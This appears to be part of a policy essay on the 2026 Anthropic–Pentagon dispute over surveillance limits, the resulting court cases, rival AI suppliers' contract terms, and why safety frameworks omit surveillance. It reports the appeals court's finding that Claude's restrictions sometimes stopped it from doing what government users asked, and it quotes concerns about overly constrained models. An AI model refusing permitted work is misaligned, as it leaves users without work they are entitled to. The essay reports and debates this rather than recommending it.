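On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since Hegseth was calling Anthropic a security risk while treating Claude as essential to national security.

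He publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

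Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 revenue overall. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures that were before her court, which limited the damage. Justice Department lawyers also interpreted the ban more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

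The courts then reached opposite conclusions about why the government had acted. On 27 August, Lin ruled that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She noted that Anthropic's bans had been in place for two years without complaint, and that the government punished the company the day after Amodei's public statement. She also cited a 4 March email in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, told Amodei that they were "very close here" to a deal. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before. Lin struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

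On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

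On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so. For now, the designation that the court upheld keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on those systems, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

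### The terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the government banned Anthropic. Google followed in April. Their terms, and the ones Anthropic wanted to keep, differ in what they prohibit and in who can check:

| Supplier | Permitted use | Limit on domestic surveillance | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Most uses, with two exceptions | No mass surveillance of Americans | Contract only |
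| OpenAI, February | "All lawful purposes" | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law | OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud and has cleared staff involved |
| OpenAI, with March additions | Unchanged | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Unchanged |
| Google, April | "Any lawful government purpose" | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, with wording about human oversight | Google has no veto and must adjust its filters at the government's request |

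The first version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon covered only "private information", which didn't rule out personal data purchased from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to change the contract after widespread criticism. The new wording, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), explicitly covers purchased data. OpenAI also says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

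The revised terms are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. They don't contain the word "mass", so deliberately tracking a single American could break them. But they prohibit only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Suppose an analyst buys location data for two million phones and has the model look for foreign spies who visited an embassy. The model returns a list that includes 3,000 Americans. The analyst could say that tracking the Americans was unintentional. Tech Policy Press raises this problem of incidental collection, and the published wording doesn't settle it.

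OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so a future Congress or president couldn't loosen the limits by changing the law. This protection is useful, but it doesn't address Amodei's complaint that existing law already allows too much. OpenAI argues more convincingly that it can enforce the limits, because it runs classifiers on its own systems and can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, whereas Anthropic had no direct view of what the Pentagon was doing with Claude.

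Google's limit looks weaker. The Next Web quotes a clause under which the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The oversight condition might apply only to weapons. If it also applies to surveillance, the Pentagon could argue that the clause permits mass surveillance if a person supervises it. The clause's "should not" is also weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's contract. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that the deal doesn't let Google veto government uses. More than 580 employees had urged Google's chief executive to refuse classified work. After signing, Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

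xAI has a classified agreement too, with language that Built In describes as similar. None of the published surveillance limits protects foreigners abroad. An American agency that used a model to profile everyone in a foreign city could comply with all of them.

### Google's abandoned pledge

Google once had a broader public commitment. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The pledge applied to any government, though it did not rule out all surveillance.

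Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They gave no specific reason for dropping the surveillance pledge, which the new principles replace with promises of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

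This is the closest any large developer has come to giving a political reason for changing its position on surveillance, but it doesn't explain why Google DeepMind's safety framework omits surveillance. The first version of the framework had no surveillance domain, though it appeared in May 2024, when the pledge was still in force. Google DeepMind published a revised version the day the company dropped the pledge, and that version didn't include surveillance either.

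### The case for leaving the limits to government

The government argues that elected leaders and existing law should govern how the armed forces use AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Fox News reports that Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The appeals court majority similarly wrote that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

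Officials also had practical worries. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. A general would understandably not want to depend on getting Anthropic's approval by phone during an operation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or switch off a model the Pentagon had already deployed, although a model can still refuse a request because of its training.

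Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of technology that the military depends on.

This is a strong argument. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that can block surveillance can also block something the public wants. The argument is weaker for domestic surveillance than for battlefield decisions, because the agencies that would conduct the surveillance are also the first to interpret the law governing it, often in secret. People who don't know that an agency has bought their data can't easily challenge the purchase in court or vote against it.

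The government's argument also concerns how models are used rather than how they are tested. Anthropic could measure how well each new Claude model unmasks anonymous accounts and publish the scores without vetoing any military operation. Congress might even find the scores helpful when deciding whether to change the law on purchased data. A conflict would arise only if the framework then required safeguards that applied to government customers.

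### Whether fear of governments explains the omission

The dispute shows that a company can suffer serious consequences for limiting surveillance. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April order in which three appeals judges described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. But Anthropic had also refused to drop its ban on lethal autonomous warfare, so nobody can tell how much of the punishment was due to surveillance. OpenAI got a written limit on domestic surveillance and kept its contract, so the Pentagon could evidently accept such a limit, at least when the contract also allowed all lawful uses.

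Fear of offending the government is a poor explanation for why Anthropic left surveillance out of its framework. The company risked billions of dollars to keep a surveillance limit in its contracts, so it would be odd if it had omitted the subject from its framework to please the same customer. It also addressed surveillance openly, criticising it in public while the court cases were under way, publishing tests of its models' ability to find people, and reporting misuse by foreign states.

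The timing also weighs against defence contracts as the explanation. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before the Pentagon began using Claude, and OpenAI last revised its framework ten months before it agreed to the classified deal. Defence contracts might explain why a company hasn't added surveillance since, but they are a less plausible reason for its absence at the start. The omission also isn't limited to large defence suppliers, since Magic, a small start-up that develops AI for programming, left surveillance out of its framework too.

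This explanation is more plausible for future frameworks than for existing ones. If Judge Lin is right about the government's motives, the Pentagon tolerated a surveillance ban for two years and punished Anthropic only after the disagreement became public. Safety frameworks are also public, so other developers may now have a reason to keep surveillance out of theirs. If the appeals court is right, the government objected to a contract term, and a commitment to run tests should be much less likely to provoke retaliation. Developers might be cautious in either case, since they can't be sure which court is right.

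A surveillance threshold could also cause more trouble with customers than a contract clause does. A contract can protect Americans without restricting foreign intelligence work, but a test of whether a model can identify the owner of an anonymous account measures much the same ability whether the owner is American or foreign. A developer that weakened this ability in response to a high score would make the model less useful to the intelligence agencies that buy it. Google would also have to reconcile any safeguard in its framework with a contract that reportedly lets the government request changes to the company's filters.

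However, the same conflict exists for hacking. The Pentagon wants models for offensive cyber operations, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind still track cyberattack capabilities. Limiting access to vetted users eases that conflict and could do the same for surveillance, though it would protect people from stalkers and foreign police much better than from their own government.

### Rival explanations

A simpler explanation is that the first frameworks grew out of work on weapons and loss of control, and later companies borrowed from them. If so, companies may never have rejected surveillance as a topic or feared a customer's reaction. This fits the early date of the omission and its presence at companies with very different customers. It explains less well why surveillance is still missing after several revisions, when Anthropic has built its own tests and Amodei has called AI surveillance a grave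 danger. Habit alone would not explain the omission by now. Companies would also need some other reason, such as the belief that usage policies are a better place for the subject.

Government testing partners may have reinforced the tendency to leave surveillance and privacy risks out of these frameworks. Developers need official help with some weapons tests because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. For example, Anthropic worked on nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American nuclear stockpile. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US government renamed its own institute that June and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

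These partners make it easier to test for weapons risks, but they have much less reason to help test for surveillance risks. Intelligence and police agencies know the most about watching large populations, and they are also likely users. A developer could therefore end up with excellent biology tests and no surveillance tests, even if nobody asked it to avoid the subject. This is a kind of political influence, but milder than the sensitivity argument assumes, because governments shape the list through the help they offer rather than through threats.

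It can't be the whole explanation, since surveillance tests need no classified knowledge. Developers also depend on government goodwill for the tests they already run. According to Lin's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams after Trump's order to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models. A developer that wanted to keep such a partner might hesitate to add a risk domain that the government disliked.

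Internal documents would best distinguish between these explanations. If a company's staff had proposed a surveillance threshold and executives had rejected it because of a government contract, that would be strong evidence for political sensitivity. If nobody had proposed one, or the proposal had failed because people couldn't agree on how severe the harm was, the case would be much weaker. No such documents are public. The emails between Amodei and Michael that Lin describes are about contract terms, and the parts she quotes don't mention safety frameworks.
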